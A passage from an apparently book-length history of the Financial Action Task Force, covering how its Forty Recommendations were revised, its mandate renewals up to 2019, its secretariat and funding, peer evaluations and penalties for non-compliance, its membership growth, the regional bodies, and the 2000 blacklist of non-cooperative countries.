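Within two years, the members began to add to the text without formally changing it. They were still passing the laws that the first version called for and did not want to change the requirements before they had finished. In 1992 they adopted interpretative notes, which were short explanations attached to individual recommendations. The FATF insisted that the notes did not alter the substance of the forty. That claim was questionable because two of the notes, on shell companies and on delaying arrests so that police could follow the money, did not belong to any existing recommendation.

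The notes let the members try out ideas before committing to them. In a 1992 note, they said that countries should take notice of launderers' use of shell companies, which exist on paper but do no business, and consider measures against it. In 1996 they moved this into the main text as Recommendation 25, though it was still only a call to consider further action. In 2003 they turned it into a set of duties on the transparency of companies and trusts.

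Two developments led to the 1996 revision. First, launderers adapted as banks tightened their checks. The FATF observed in 1992 that laundering had moved partly to businesses that the rules did not yet fully cover, some of which were willing participants. The members therefore named currency exchange offices in the revised text and made governments responsible for applying the rules to them. They listed twelve kinds of financial activity, from lending to money changing, and told countries to consider covering any other business that carried them out. They also added a recommendation on new technologies that might make it easier to stay anonymous.

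A system that covered only banks could miss a great deal. Of the 8,754 reports that Belgium received in 1998, currency exchange offices sent 6,482 and banks sent 1,583, according to the FATF. But in Norway, where banks did the currency exchange themselves, they sent nearly all the reports.

Second, members no longer saw laundering as a drug problem. Officials had found in 1992 that people who laundered the proceeds of bank fraud and customs fraud used virtually the same methods as drug launderers, and often belonged to the same organisations. And a bank clerk who sees a suspicious transfer cannot tell which crime produced the money. The revised Recommendation 4 required each country to extend the laundering offence to the proceeds of serious crimes, but let it decide which crimes were serious.

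Here too, the members wrote down what most of them were already doing. In 1993, ten of the 26 member countries and territories had a laundering offence that went beyond drugs. By 1996, when the members revised the text, FATF figures show that 19 did. The new duty mainly affected the other seven. The last two, Japan and Singapore, passed their laws in the second half of 1999.

The 1996 revision did not make the whole text firmer. By the sorting rule above, six recommendations still called only for consideration or study, the same number as in 1990. The duty to cover serious crimes was no longer among them, but shell companies had been added. Of the five questions the members had put off in 1990, they had partly settled one, the coverage of businesses other than banks. On a second, monitoring cash at borders, the text now called for consideration rather than study. The other three had changed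 little.

By the end of the decade, experts had examined each member country twice and found many faults. In its review of those examinations, the FATF found that lawyers, accountants and notaries were increasingly involved in laundering schemes, knowingly or not, and that only a few countries had rules for them. Hardly anybody supervised the agents who set up companies for clients. Banks had trouble finding out who really owned an account. Many banks tried to understand a customer's business as well as check a passport, but often no formal rule required them to.

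The 2003 revision dealt with each of these faults. It extended the duties of banks, in adapted form, to casinos, estate agents, dealers in precious metals and stones, lawyers, notaries, accountants, and firms that create companies and trusts. Lawyers kept an exemption for information covered by professional secrecy. The FATF had described lawyers who specialised in exploiting secrecy laws as early as 1992, eleven years before it extended these duties to the profession.

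Banks now had to carry out "customer due diligence", which meant finding out who ultimately owned or controlled a customer, what the account was for, and whether later transactions fitted that purpose. The new rule applied to every customer, whereas the old rule on true identity had applied only when a banker had doubts. Banks had to take extra care with senior foreign officials, who might be depositing bribes, and could not deal with shell banks, which have no physical presence anywhere. Each country had previously decided for itself which crimes counted as serious, but the members now set a minimum of twenty categories, including fraud, corruption and insider trading.

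The terrorist attacks of September 2001 gave the FATF another reason to revise the rules, and it added terrorist financing to several of them. But most of the changes came from weaknesses that examiners had reported before the attacks.

The standard still had forty recommendations, but it had become far longer. FATF's *The 40 Recommendations* (2004) includes new groups of rules on the powers and resources of national authorities and on who owns companies. According to the IMF, which also carried out assessments, assessors checked countries against it and the separate rules on terrorist financing using a manual with over 200 essential criteria. A finance official who agreed to the few pages of recommendations in 1990 could not have foreseen this. A government that joins early has reason to be careful, because it may be agreeing to a process whose later demands it cannot yet see, whereas critics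 of soft rules tend to worry that the rules will stay soft.

### Compliance on paper

One objection to the 1990 text is that a government could satisfy it by changing very little. A country that permitted banks to report their suspicions complied with Recommendation 16 even if no bank ever did so. Recommendation 5 only required a country to consider extending its money laundering offence to other crimes, so a country that considered this and decided against it had also complied. Other governments could then point to a shared standard that had not made it any harder for drug dealers to launder money.

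The FATF's own evidence partly supports the objection. Members had more trouble complying with the rules on foreign branches and on customers from weakly regulated countries than with most others, and the FATF said this was partly because the wording imposed "less clear-cut obligations". In 1992 about half of the members still allowed banks to warn customers that they were being reported. The Recommendations said that banks should not do this, but left each country to decide whether a legal ban was appropriate.

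But the clearer, stricter rule had little effect in several countries. By the end of 1999, every member except Canada required most financial institutions to report suspicions. Yet between 1996 and 1998, Japan received an average of nine reports a year, Turkey 20 and Singapore 45, while Britain received almost 15,000. At the time, Japan and Singapore required reports only about drug money, and Turkey's system was new. Some countries had no penalty for banks that failed to report.

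Austria is a still better example. It had helped to write the 1990 text, and the sentence against anonymous accounts is one of the plainest in it. Yet Austria let savers keep passbooks without giving their names throughout the 1990s. The Austrian government understood the rule but did not want to apply it. The FATF's 2012 version says that banks "should be prohibited" from keeping such accounts, but that wording would not have made the rule any clearer to the Austrian government.

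The number of reports is also a poor measure of success. British prosecutors used only 136 of the 14,129 reports from 1998, though the authorities estimated that about a third of reports gave them useful intelligence. Most members could not say what had happened to their reports. The FATF concluded that missing statistics made it difficult to judge whether the systems worked. Because of these gaps, neither side of this argument can prove that the rules reduced laundering, although the record shows which laws changed and when.

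The soft text can be defended on the grounds that it secured an agreement which members could tighten later. Within six years they had tightened the rules on reporting and predicate offences, and the group had grown from 16 members to 28. The early text had given each government time to build a system, find out what it cost and see that banks in other countries bore the same burden, so opponents of a duty in 1990 had less to lose by accepting it in 1996.

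It is harder to show that the softness was necessary. Nobody can know whether a text with compulsory reporting would have failed in 1990 or only been delayed until 1991. Governments accepted a binding duty soon afterwards in the European directive, although they did so in a community that already had courts and a legislature. When the members tightened the recommendations, they made firm rules where most of them had already changed their laws, but moved slowly on routine cash reports, where their systems differed.

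On balance, the defence of the soft wording is stronger for the rules on banks and crimes than for those on cooperation between courts. The wording delayed a duty to report by about six years, during which a member could comply with the text without requiring any bank to tell the police anything. In return, the governments with the most bank secrecy stayed in the group and took part in every later revision. The FATF still tells countries to use measures "adapted to their particular circumstances", so they keep some of the freedom the 1990 text gave them.

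The bargain also depended on the members meeting again, since a weak rule is a reasonable first step if the same governments will later strengthen it. In April 1990 they had no assurance of this. The G7 leaders had asked the task force for one report, and publishing it completed the group's mandate.

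## Deciding whether to continue: fixed terms, a borrowed secretariat and the open-ended mandate of 2019

Governments have extended the task force's mandate seven times, first within weeks of its report. In May 1990 the members' finance ministers agreed to reconvene the group for a second year, again with France in the chair, and the G7 leaders endorsed this at their Houston summit in July. The leaders wanted the group to assess how countries were carrying out the Forty Recommendations, help them do so and add to the text where necessary. As in Paris, they set a deadline, with the new report due before their next summit. They also opened the group to every OECD country and financial centre that accepted the recommendations.

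A second year was easy to justify because hardly any country had had time to change its laws. It also committed the members to little more than another round of meetings.

### From one report to four continuing tasks

The next decision went further. In June 1991 the finance ministers, or other responsible ministers, of all the members agreed that the task force would continue for "at least the next three years", as FATF recorded in its annual report for 1991–92. They gave it four tasks:

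- have the members report on their own progress and examine one another;
- coordinate efforts to persuade other countries to adopt the recommendations;
- follow changes in laundering methods, make further recommendations and exchange information on enforcement;
- stand ready to help agencies in different countries cooperate from day to day.

The FATF completed its 1989 task with one report, but these four tasks would never be finished because launderers would keep changing their methods and countries would keep amending their laws. The FATF became a continuing body in substance in 1991, although its ministers did not give it an open-ended mandate until 2019.

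Control of the group had also moved away from the G7 leaders. When they met in London in July 1991, a month after the ministers' decision, they only welcomed the progress and asked to see the next report. Sweden and Switzerland now had a say over the FATF's survival alongside the United States, and the group no longer depended on being mentioned in a summit declaration. Iceland and Singapore joined that year, and the group then included every OECD country. The members then paused admissions to keep the group efficient.

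| Decision | Taken by | New term | Reason or occasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| May and July 1990 | Members' finance ministers, then the G7 leaders at Houston | One year | To assess and help the use of the Forty Recommendations |
| June 1991 | Ministers of all members | At least three years | The four continuing tasks |
| 1994 | Members | Five years, to 1999 | The three years agreed in 1991 had run out |
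| April 1998 | Ministers | Five years, 1999 to 2004 | To spread the standard to all regions of the world |
| May 2004 | Ministers, in Paris | Eight years, to December 2012 | The new work on terrorist financing; stability and continuity |
| 20 April 2012 | Ministers | Eight years, to 2020 | The old term was ending, and the members had just revised the standard |
| 12 April 2019 | Ministers, in Washington | No end date | The threats are lasting and need a lasting commitment |

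The annual report for 1991–92 shows that governments first agreed to a term of nine months, then to a year, then to at least three years. A legal commentary on the *Financial Action Task Force Mandate (2012-2020)* is therefore wrong to treat 1989 to 1994 as a single term, though it is right that 1994 was a real break. Agreeing to five years from the start would have been a much bolder decision than the one the founders took.

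The members planned around the three-year term, aiming to examine every member by the end of their fifth session in mid-1994, when the term ran out. They also numbered their yearly sessions as if each were a new task force. The report for 1991–92 came from "FATF-III", and FATF's *Annual Report 1996-1997* (1997) still had "FATF-VIII" on its cover. By then the members had begun to review what should happen after 1999, two years before they had to.

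The FATF renewed its mandate in 2004, after the biggest change in its work, the addition of terrorist financing in 2001. The 33 members chose a record eight-year term. BFSB's *FATF Renews Mandate*, a notice from the financial services board of the Bahamas, gives the FATF's stated reasons, which were that it now had more to do and that members wanted stability and continuity. The members also agreed to keep its activities focused and to allow for a possible review halfway through the term. They revised the mandate in 2008 but kept the end date.

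In 2004 the members treated the larger task as a reason for a longer term, though a sceptical finance ministry might have argued that new and untested work called for a shorter one.

### The secretariat at the OECD

While France held the presidency, French officials could keep the files and arrange the meetings. Once the presidency rotated every year, the group needed staff who stayed from one presidency to the next, so the members set up a small specialised unit inside the OECD in Paris when Switzerland took over. The FATF's anniversary brochure, *25 years and beyond*, dates the secretariat to 1992, but the annual report finished in June 1992 puts its start after a meeting in September 1991. The unit had to draft the first evaluation reports, and examiners evaluated France in January 1992, so it was probably at work by the turn of the year.

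The OECD was a convenient host. All its member countries belonged to the FATF, and the task force held five of its six rounds of meetings in 1991–92 at OECD headquarters. The OECD could also sign employment contracts and rent offices, which is difficult for a group without a treaty.

Under the *Financial Action Task Force Mandate* (2019), the staff follow the instructions of the FATF's president, not the OECD. The president must follow any directions from the plenary, which appoints the executive secretary on the president's proposal. The president comes from a member government but, when acting as president, owes a duty "entirely to the FATF".

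The president is in charge on paper, but the secretariat's staff stay longer. Vincent Schmoll joined the secretariat in 1998 and was its deputy executive secretary when he died in February 2024. He advised 24 presidents over those years, according to FATF (2025). An official with that record knows why the members chose a particular wording fifteen years earlier, which a president on a one-year term could hardly learn in time.

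### Staff and money

FATF's *Annual Report 2018-2019* (2019) put the secretariat at 39 people in June 2019. Five years later it had 68, including 51 who worked on policy and 8 whom governments had seconded or lent. The budget more than doubled between 2018 and 2024:

| € million | 2018 | 2019 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 4.5 | 6.2 | 9.8 | 10.5 |
| Overhead charged by the OECD | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
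| Travel, meetings, IT and other costs | 1.4 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| Total | 6.2 | 9.2 | 14.1 | 14.3 |

The budget rose most sharply between 2018 and 2019, by 48 per cent. Members had probably settled the 2019 figure before their ministers made the mandate open-ended that April, so that change does not explain the increase.

These sums are small for a body that sets a worldwide standard because they exclude most labour costs. Member governments pay the officials who chair the working groups and the experts who evaluate other countries.

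The members share the core cost by a method borrowed from the OECD. Every member country pays the same base fee, plus an amount that depends mainly on the size of its economy. The mandate does not give the percentage that the base fees must cover. If fees totalled €9.5 million and base fees made up 30 per cent of that, each of the 38 member countries would owe a base fee of €75,000. That is a trivial sum for a finance ministry, and much less than the new duties cost its banks.

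The remaining money is less secure. In the FATF's figures for 2023–24, voluntary contributions from some members for specific projects made up 34 per cent of the budget, or nearly €5 million. A government can stop these payments without leaving the FATF, and can choose which projects to fund. The FATF's *Declaration of the Ministers of the Financial Action Task Force* (2022) committed ministers to regular contributions sufficient for their priorities. In their 2024 declaration of the same title, they promised to increase core funding, which suggests that they had not fully kept the first commitment.

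### How the end date disappeared

The 2019 decision began as a more ambitious plan. In 2016 the FATF began reviewing its mandate with support from the G20, a group of large economies that includes China, India and Brazil as well as the G7. Before the G20's Hamburg summit, the FATF reported to the group's leaders that its plenary had agreed on revisions in June 2017. According to Tilahun's *The Re-organization of the FATF as an International Legal Person*, the plenary also decided to explore whether the FATF should become a formal international organisation. A legal person can own property, employ staff and make contracts in its own name.

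In March 2018 the FATF justified this to the G20's finance ministers and central bankers on the grounds that it had evolved "from a temporary forum to a sustained public and political commitment" (FATF, 2018). In April 2019 the FATF's own ministers used the same words to justify removing the end date from its mandate. By then the plan for a formal organisation had been dropped. The new mandate made the FATF permanent without changing its legal form, and it created no legal rights or obligations. The ministers did not publicly explain why they kept that form, but the OECD already provided staff and offices, so the practical gain from a treaty would have been modest.

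Marshall Billingslea, an American official who was then president of the FATF, argued in a speech to ministers in Washington that the task force needed a long-term commitment and the resources to go with it (FATF 2019). He also said that FATF ministers had last met in 2012 and that a review of the task force's priorities was "long overdue". He proposed that they meet every four years, but they decided to meet every two.

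The ministers voted unanimously in substance, whatever the procedure was, and the mandate took effect the same day, more than a year before the old one expired. They changed four things:

| | Before | Under the 2019 mandate |
|---|---|---|
| End date | 2020 | None |
| Ministers' meetings | No regular schedule; none between 2012 and 2019 | Every two years from 2022, with extra meetings on request |
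| President | One year | Two years, not renewable |
| Vice-president | One year, then president | Two years, starting halfway through a president's term |

Because the terms are staggered, the president and vice-president no longer leave office together, and the vice-president no longer automatically becomes president. Jeremy Weil of Canada became vice-president in July 2023, in the middle of the term of T. Raja Kumar of Singapore. When Kumar left a year later, Elisa de Anda Madrazo of Mexico succeeded him and Weil remained vice-president. The ministers hoped that longer terms would make the presidency more visible, and a two-year term also gives a president time to finish some of the work he or she starts.

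The FATF justified its open-ended mandate by calling money laundering, terrorist financing and proliferation financing "enduring concerns" (FATF, 2019). This does not explain the timing, since nobody in 1994 expected the laundering of drug money to end by 1999. The FATF's position had changed more than the threat. By 2019 most of the world had accepted the standard and agreed to be evaluated, and many countries were still awaiting evaluation in the round then under way. Two weeks before the ministers met, the United Nations Security Council had urged all countries to apply the standard. The FATF also asks governments to follow reform plans for years and evaluates them about once a decade, which is less convincing if its own mandate is due to expire.

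### The ministers' meetings of 2022, 2024 and 2026

At their first regular meeting, on 21 April 2022, the ministers called the FATF a "permanent body", a plainer statement than any in their 2019 text. Their priorities for two years included better information on who really owns companies, more recovery of criminal assets and stronger regional bodies. They also pledged to correct the significant gaps in their own countries' laws. They declared that Russia's invasion of Ukraine ran counter to the FATF's core principles, but the FATF did not suspend Russia until ten months later.

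The ministers met again on 18 April 2024. Apart from the promise on funding, their main decisions were about the new round of evaluations. They wanted evaluations to be more frequent and to focus on results, and agreed to supply the experts. They also agreed to refine the criteria for choosing which countries the FATF reviews for serious weaknesses, because many of the listed countries had little administrative capacity and some posed little danger to the financial system.

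The third meeting took place in Washington on 17 April 2026, alongside the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. According to FATF's *Ministerial Declaration of the Financial Action Task Force* (2026), the ministers gave particular attention to fraud, including organised scam centres and the misuse of artificial intelligence. They also supported the "risk-based approach", under which governments and banks focus most of their effort on the greatest risks. A summary by the Mexican institute of public accountants, IMCP (2026), adds that they promised to strengthen the FATF's principles of internal governance and its commitment to the private sector. Those principles cover, among other things, how a country becomes a member and how the FATF recruits its leaders. The ministers will meet again in 2028.

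So far the ministers have kept to their own schedule. They have used the meetings to choose priorities and promise resources, and have left the mandate open-ended.

### Were the fixed terms useful?

Fixed terms made joining a smaller commitment. In 1989 a Swiss or Austrian finance minister had to defend only nine months of meetings and a report. The 1990 extension added one more year, and by 1991 officials from these countries knew their colleagues and had helped to write the rules. The short terms are a plausible explanation of how the G7 attracted countries with strong bank secrecy, but no government is on record as saying that it joined because the group was temporary. Later members did not need that reassurance. Malaysia joined in 2016, during an eight-year term, and Indonesia in 2023, when the mandate had no end date. By then the FATF was important enough that a large economy had more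 to lose by staying outside than by joining.

An end date should also force governments to ask whether a body is still worth having. The early ones did make ministers decide what the FATF was for, and the decisions of 1991 and 1998 each produced a new programme. But as the terms grew longer, they prompted fewer decisions. Ministers went seven years without meeting under the last fixed term, but have met three times in the same length of time under the open-ended mandate. A review evidently did not require a deadline either, since the FATF began a strategic review of its evaluations in 2019, just after it lost its end date, and finished it in time for ministers to welcome the results in 2022.

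The stronger objection is that renewal became routine. The terms grew from one year to three, five and eight, and the FATF's tasks grew with them. Members are not known to have seriously considered closing the FATF or narrowing its mandate at any renewal. In 2004 they wanted its activities to concentrate on the necessary issues, and under the 2019 mandate the FATF is to accept new tasks only where it has something particular to contribute. This cautious wording removed no existing tasks. The FATF keeps its deliberations confidential to make consensus easier, so a government may have argued unsuccessfully for closure without this being known.

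Routine renewal mattered more because it was not clear that the FATF was succeeding. When it celebrated its thirtieth birthday in Florida in June 2019, the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, asked what there was to celebrate besides endurance, given repeated scandals over corruption, organised crime and sanctions evasion. RUSI's *The Financial Action Task Force Should Embrace the Opportunity to Reform* said that, for those present at the founding, the FATF's longevity had been "far from assured". The FATF's own figures gave RUSI's criticism some support. Of the 75 countries with published evaluations by that month, only a third had reached a high or substantial level in understanding and coordinating action against their risks. Ministers had removed the mandate's end date in April, and in their public statements they did not make permanence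 depend on better results.

The short terms of 1989 to 1994 were probably the most useful. They made joining a smaller commitment when the group had no reputation, and each gave the members a specific piece of work to finish. The eight-year terms had few of these advantages. They were too long to reassure hesitant governments or keep ministers involved, yet they still left the staff and budget without a guaranteed future.

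Fixed terms also carried a risk that the FATF never had to face. Its plenary decides by consensus, and if ministers follow the same rule, any member can end a fixed-term body by refusing to renew it. Under an open-ended mandate, an unhappy member can leave or block particular decisions, but the body continues. The 2012 mandate would have expired in 2020, a little over a year before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. If it had run until the end of 2022, the other members might have had to ask Russia to agree to the FATF's survival while condemning its invasion. Founders who combine fixed terms with consensus need to settle in advance what happens if members cannot agree to renew.

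## Getting members and outsiders to comply

Members began checking on one another before they had a secretariat. In their second year, 1990–91, each filled in a questionnaire on how far it had carried out the Forty Recommendations. Over the next ten years they added visits by foreign examiners, a series of penalties, and a public list of countries outside the group. Each addition could put more pressure on a government than the last. A questionnaire meant paperwork and an evaluation might embarrass officials in front of their colleagues, but a public warning could lose a country's banks business.

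### Members grade themselves

The answers to the 1991 questionnaire went into a grid, with a grade of A, B or C for each recommendation. The grades presumably meant done, planned and neither, because the FATF later said that members had simply answered yes or no on whether they had implemented a recommendation or intended to. Nobody checked the answers. A ministry with a bill before parliament and one with only a vague plan could both say they intended to act. The FATF admitted in 1991 that the answers were subjective and not fit to publish.

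Even with this much freedom, members resisted three recommendations. Number 21 told banks to take special care with business from countries with weak rules. Numbers 23 and 24 asked governments only to study or consider measures on cash at borders and routine cash reports. Members probably resisted number 21 because banks could not apply it without knowing which countries had weak rules, and few governments would have wanted to name a neighbour on their own. From 1996 the members named countries jointly, and number 21 became their main means of pressure.

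For 1991–92 two working groups wrote a better questionnaire, which asked how and to what extent a country had carried out each recommendation. Every member answered, and the FATF summarised the results without naming countries. Compliance was modest, given that all the governments had endorsed the recommendations. All but two had signed the Vienna Convention, but only ten had ratified it. A slight majority had made laundering drug money a crime. Slightly over half said that their banks applied Recommendation 21, and nearly half had some means of detecting cash at the border. Governments still interpreted the questions differently, and the FATF conceded that it could not measure compliance exactly until members examined one another.

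The self-assessment became an annual exercise. The FATF counted how many of 26 countries and territories complied with each compulsory recommendation on the financial system. The average was 10 in 1993, 16 in 1994 and 18 in 1995, but it took until 1999 to reach about 20. Most of the improvement came between 1993 and 1994. The deadline for the European directive was January 1993, so the directive may have contributed as much as the FATF's checking.

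### Why governments let others examine them

The members agreed in April 1991 to evaluate one another, and settled the procedure that September. They needed more assurance than self-assessment could give. A government that had made its own banks pay for new checks would want to know that banks in Zurich and Luxembourg were paying for them too, and the Swiss or Luxembourg authorities' own assessment was poor evidence of that.

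The procedure also limited the risk to governments that agreed to it. Every member would be examined in turn, so a country that examined others unfairly could expect the same treatment later. The country under review saw the draft report and could dispute it. The full report stayed confidential, and the FATF stressed that every stage depended on consent. Finance ministries already knew the method, because OECD countries had long reviewed one another's economic policies.

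In 1991 the members had no agreed procedure for responding to a bad report, but they agreed to be examined while the consequences were still mild. Settling penalties first would have given the countries with the most to lose good reason to delay the whole scheme.

### The first round, 1992 to 1995

An evaluation also began with a questionnaire, but this one was the same for every country, and a team of outsiders tested the answers. The FATF's president chose at least three examiners, normally a lawyer, a financial expert and a law enforcement officer, each from a different country. They usually spent three working days interviewing bankers and officials from the ministries, the central bank, the police and customs. The secretariat then drafted a report from their findings and sent it to the country for comment. The legal and financial working groups discussed the draft together, and delegates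 chosen from other members led the questioning. The plenary approved the final version.

Examiners could find problems that a form would miss. According to one report, Britain took an average of ten months to answer a foreign request for legal assistance. Britain could provide such assistance on paper, but ten months might well have been too long for an investigator chasing a bank transfer.

Countries volunteered to be examined first, and the early results were favourable. France, examined in January 1992, had made reporting compulsory well beyond the banks, and the FATF called its system "a real model". It said Britain could "serve as a model" too. Australia complied with 39 of the 40 recommendations and lacked only ratification of the Vienna Convention. Sweden, the weakest of the four, had few specific rules for banks, but its criminal law already covered the proceeds of any crime. The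 French and British laws did not, and the examiners suggested extending them.

The mild tone was deliberate, because the members had agreed that reports should encourage rather than criticise. A country with hardly any laws in place escaped criticism if it could show that it intended to pass some. In its review of the decade, the FATF thought that a stricter approach might have been better in the long run. It also found that some countries evaluated early had failed a significant number of recommendations without having to report back, while countries evaluated in 1994 and 1995 did have to. The FATF's explanation was that the later countries had been given more time, which is reasonable, but countries that volunteered early were still evaluated less strictly.

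Members did not share the work of mutual evaluations equally. The United States supplied 13 examiners, Britain 9 and France 8, together more than a third of the places in the first round. Ireland, Singapore, Spain and Turkey supplied none. Some members had few experts to send, and a country without a working system could hardly send someone who had experience running one. As a result, officials from three G7 countries had an outsized part in deciding what counted as good practice.

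The first round ended in June 1995, a year later than planned. When examiners returned for the second round, members had acted on about half of the suggestions, though a few had acted on only about a tenth and others on up to nine tenths. Some governments disagreed with the advice, some had constitutional difficulties, and some had not managed to change their laws in the four years between visits. This is a reasonable result for a three-day visit and a confidential report of 12 to 14 pages, although governments would have made some of these changes anyway.

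### A second round and public results

In the second round, from February 1996 to June 1999, evaluators examined whether the laws worked. Their reports were nearly twice as long as those from the first round and more direct. But follow-up still depended on compliance with the compulsory recommendations, so a country that had passed the required law but hardly used it was less likely to face follow-up than a country without one.

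The plenary's debates also became "somewhat formal and less productive", as the FATF admitted. At first the plenary spent half a day on each country. From February 1998 it had four reports to discuss at every meeting and gave each two hours or less. In every case the examiners and the country had already agreed on the wording, sometimes after more than a day of talks outside the meeting room.

Outsiders saw only summaries, which the FATF printed in its annual reports from 1992. A country could release its own full report, but by the end of the second round the secretariat knew of only two that had, Ireland and the Netherlands. Both expected their freedom of information rules to require it. The FATF began routinely publishing full reports in its third round, from 2005.

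Secrecy probably made officials more candid and the first visits easier to agree to. For more than a decade, it also prevented banks, journalists and parliaments from comparing what examiners had found with what ministers told them. If a government ignored a confidential report, only officials of other governments knew, and many of those governments had faults of their own.

### When a member failed

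In September 1995 the members adopted a formal policy for those that did not comply. It had five steps:

1. The member reports regularly to the plenary on its progress, within a fixed period.
2. The FATF's president writes to the responsible ministers.
3. A high-level mission visits the country.
4. The FATF issues a public statement under Recommendation 21, so that banks elsewhere take special care with the country's business.
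5. The FATF suspends the country's membership until it complies.

The two rounds produced twelve follow-ups, nine of which ended at the first step, where the country only had to report back. Those nine included the United States, which volunteered, as well as Japan, Canada and Sweden. Greece also received a letter. Among members, only Turkey and Austria faced a public statement. The FATF used the same kind of statement against the Seychelles, which was not a member and so could not be suspended.

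| | Seychelles | Turkey | Austria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | A 1995 law offering large foreign investors immunity from prosecution | No criminal offence of money laundering | Savings books without the owner's name |
| Steps taken | Public statement, February 1996 | Progress reports, letter, mission; public statement, September 1996 | Progress reports, letter, mission, public statement; threat of suspension, February 2000 |
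| Time from first fault or report | More than four years | 21 months from the plenary's discussion of the report | Three years from the discussion of the second report |
| Result | The government never brought the law into force, and repealed it in 2000 | Laundering became a crime in November 1996 | Parliament voted in June 2000 to abolish the books |

In November 1995 the Seychelles passed its Economic Development Act, which promised immunity to anyone who invested at least $10 million, with exceptions for violence and drug trafficking in the islands. A trafficker who had earned the money elsewhere could buy protection from the courts. The FATF asked its members to have their banks look closely at business with the Seychelles. This was about as easy a case as the FATF could have found, since the country was tiny and the law almost impossible to defend. Even so, the Seychelles did not repeal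 the act for more than four years, although it never took effect.

Turkey was a harder case because it was a member. It had joined in 1990–91, and by 1996 it was the only member with no law against money laundering, even for drug money. The plenary discussed its report in February 1995, and the first three steps produced no law. Two months after the public statement, Turkey had one. The law might have come that autumn without the statement, though perhaps not so fast. The FATF blamed much of the earlier delay on the frequent lack of a government able to pass laws, and a new coalition had taken office in June 1996.

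The law did not fix the system, and Turkey had to report back again after its second evaluation in June 1999.

Austrian savers had used anonymous savings books for generations, and anyone who held a book and knew its password could withdraw the money. The first four steps of the FATF's follow-up policy did not persuade the government to abolish the books. In February 2000 the FATF announced that it would suspend Austria on 15 June unless the government committed itself to abolishing them and put a bill before parliament. Parliament passed the law that June. Banks stopped opening anonymous books in November 2000, and existing ones had to be phased out from mid-2002.

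The threat of suspension worked within four months, after nearly three years of milder pressure. The European Commission was also taking Austria to court over the same books under the 1991 directive, so Austria would probably have had to give them up eventually, but the FATF's deadline better explains why it did so in June 2000. As a small, rich country that relied partly on banking, Austria had good reason to avoid becoming the first member that the FATF suspended.

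These cases give only limited support to the five-step policy. Each concerned a single law that a parliament could pass or repeal, so everyone could see whether the country had complied. The FATF did not have to judge whether police, courts and thousands of bank clerks were doing their jobs. It also did not suspend any of its largest members, whose consensus it needed to make decisions.

### From 16 members to 40

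The FATF grew quickly at first. Twelve members joined in 1990 and 1991, and then nobody for nine years.

| Year | New members | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | The founders | 16 |
| 1990–91 | Denmark, Finland, Greece, Hong Kong, Ireland, New Zealand, Norway, Portugal, Turkey, the Gulf Cooperation Council | 26 |
| 1991 | Iceland, Singapore | 28 |
| 2000 | Argentina, Brazil, Mexico | 31 |
| 2003 | Russia, South Africa | 33 |
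| 2007 | China | 34 |
| 2009 | South Korea | 35 |
| 2010 | India | 36 |
| 2016 | Malaysia | 37 |
| 2018 | Israel | 38 |
| 2019 | Saudi Arabia | 39 |
| 2023 | Indonesia | 40 |

The first expansion added Hong Kong and Singapore, which had not joined in 1989. It also added members whose laws were far behind, especially Turkey. The founders had asked new members only to accept the recommendations, and then spent much of the 1990s getting some of these governments to carry them out.

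From 2000 the FATF began evaluating candidates before making them full members. A candidate usually sat in as an observer first and became a full member only if its evaluation was good enough. China became an observer in 2005 and a member in 2007. This gave the FATF influence over a large country before that country had a vote, when a government that wants to join is most willing to change its laws. Once a country is a member, it can help block decisions, including decisions about itself.

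Later members also held the presidency. According to the FATF's list of presidents, Hong Kong held it in 2001–02, South Africa in 2005–06, Brazil in 2008–09, Russia in 2013–14 and China in 2019–20. South Africa's turn came two years after it joined, and Argentina's came after seventeen. These governments could set priorities and take part in the revisions of 2003 and 2012, but the rotation did not let them rewrite what the founders had agreed.

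### The regional bodies

The FATF's forty members are only a fifth of the countries that apply the standard. After it paused admissions, it needed another way to reach the rest.

Outside its membership, the FATF began with territories that its members controlled or had close ties with, including some of the larger offshore centres. Each member government asked its territories to endorse the Forty Recommendations, and they generally did. The territories also took part in the self-assessment. For other countries, the FATF planned three stages: conferences to introduce the subject, regional groups in which neighbours would put pressure on one another, and direct approaches by individual members to the most difficult countries.

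The FATF's outreach to non-members began in the Caribbean, a sensible place to start because the region lay between the cocaine producers and the American market and had many offshore banks. Governments from the region had met in Aruba in 1990, and the Caribbean Financial Action Task Force held a technical workshop in Jamaica in May 1992 and a ministerial conference later that year. Elsewhere the FATF was still introducing itself. It made a presentation to central bankers from South-East Asia and met officials from Hungary, Poland and Czechoslovakia in Paris.

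The Asia/Pacific Group and the European committee now called Moneyval started in 1997. By the end of 2000 there were also regional groups for eastern and southern Africa, West Africa, Central Africa and South America. Groups for Eurasia and for the Middle East and North Africa brought the total to nine in 2004. All nine are associate members of the FATF and have a place at its plenary.

The regional bodies helped the FATF cover about two hundred governments. It did not have the staff to evaluate them all, and although forty governments can look for consensus in one room, two hundred probably could not. Neighbours also know one another's languages, legal traditions and banks. A government in a regional body can examine its neighbours and argue about how the standard applies to them, but the FATF kept the most important power, deciding what the standard is, for its own members. A country such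 as Jamaica is represented at the plenary through its regional body and has no vote of its own there.

### The first blacklist

In 2000 the FATF moved from warning individual countries to listing them, and began applying its rules, with penalties, to countries that had not written them. It reviewed 29 countries and territories outside its membership against 25 criteria drawn from its own standard, and in June named 15 of them as non-cooperative, including the Bahamas, the Cayman Islands, Liechtenstein, Panama, Israel and Russia. It added eight more in 2001, among them Indonesia, Nigeria and Ukraine. Members told their banks to take special care with business from the listed places, and the FATF called for tougher countermeasures against three that moved too slowly: Nauru, Ukraine and Myanmar. Myanmar was the last to be removed, in October 2006. A new review group then took over the work,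 and since February 2010 the FATF has published its current grey and black lists.

Many of those countries objected that this was unfair. They had no vote on the Forty Recommendations or on the criteria, and the governments judging them competed with them for the same deposits. The Bahamas, the Cayman Islands and Panama were listed even though they belonged to the Caribbean regional body. The members' own record strengthened the complaint. No member was listed, yet according to the FATF, only 20 of its 26 member countries and territories fully complied with the rule on identifying customers in 1999, and only 16 with the rule on helping other countries seize and confiscate criminal money.

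The FATF answered that rules against laundering cannot work if launderers can move to countries without them. It had written in 1992 that its aim "cannot be achieved in isolation". It could also point out that the countries under review had seen the draft reports and commented on them, and that it had threatened to suspend Austria only months before.

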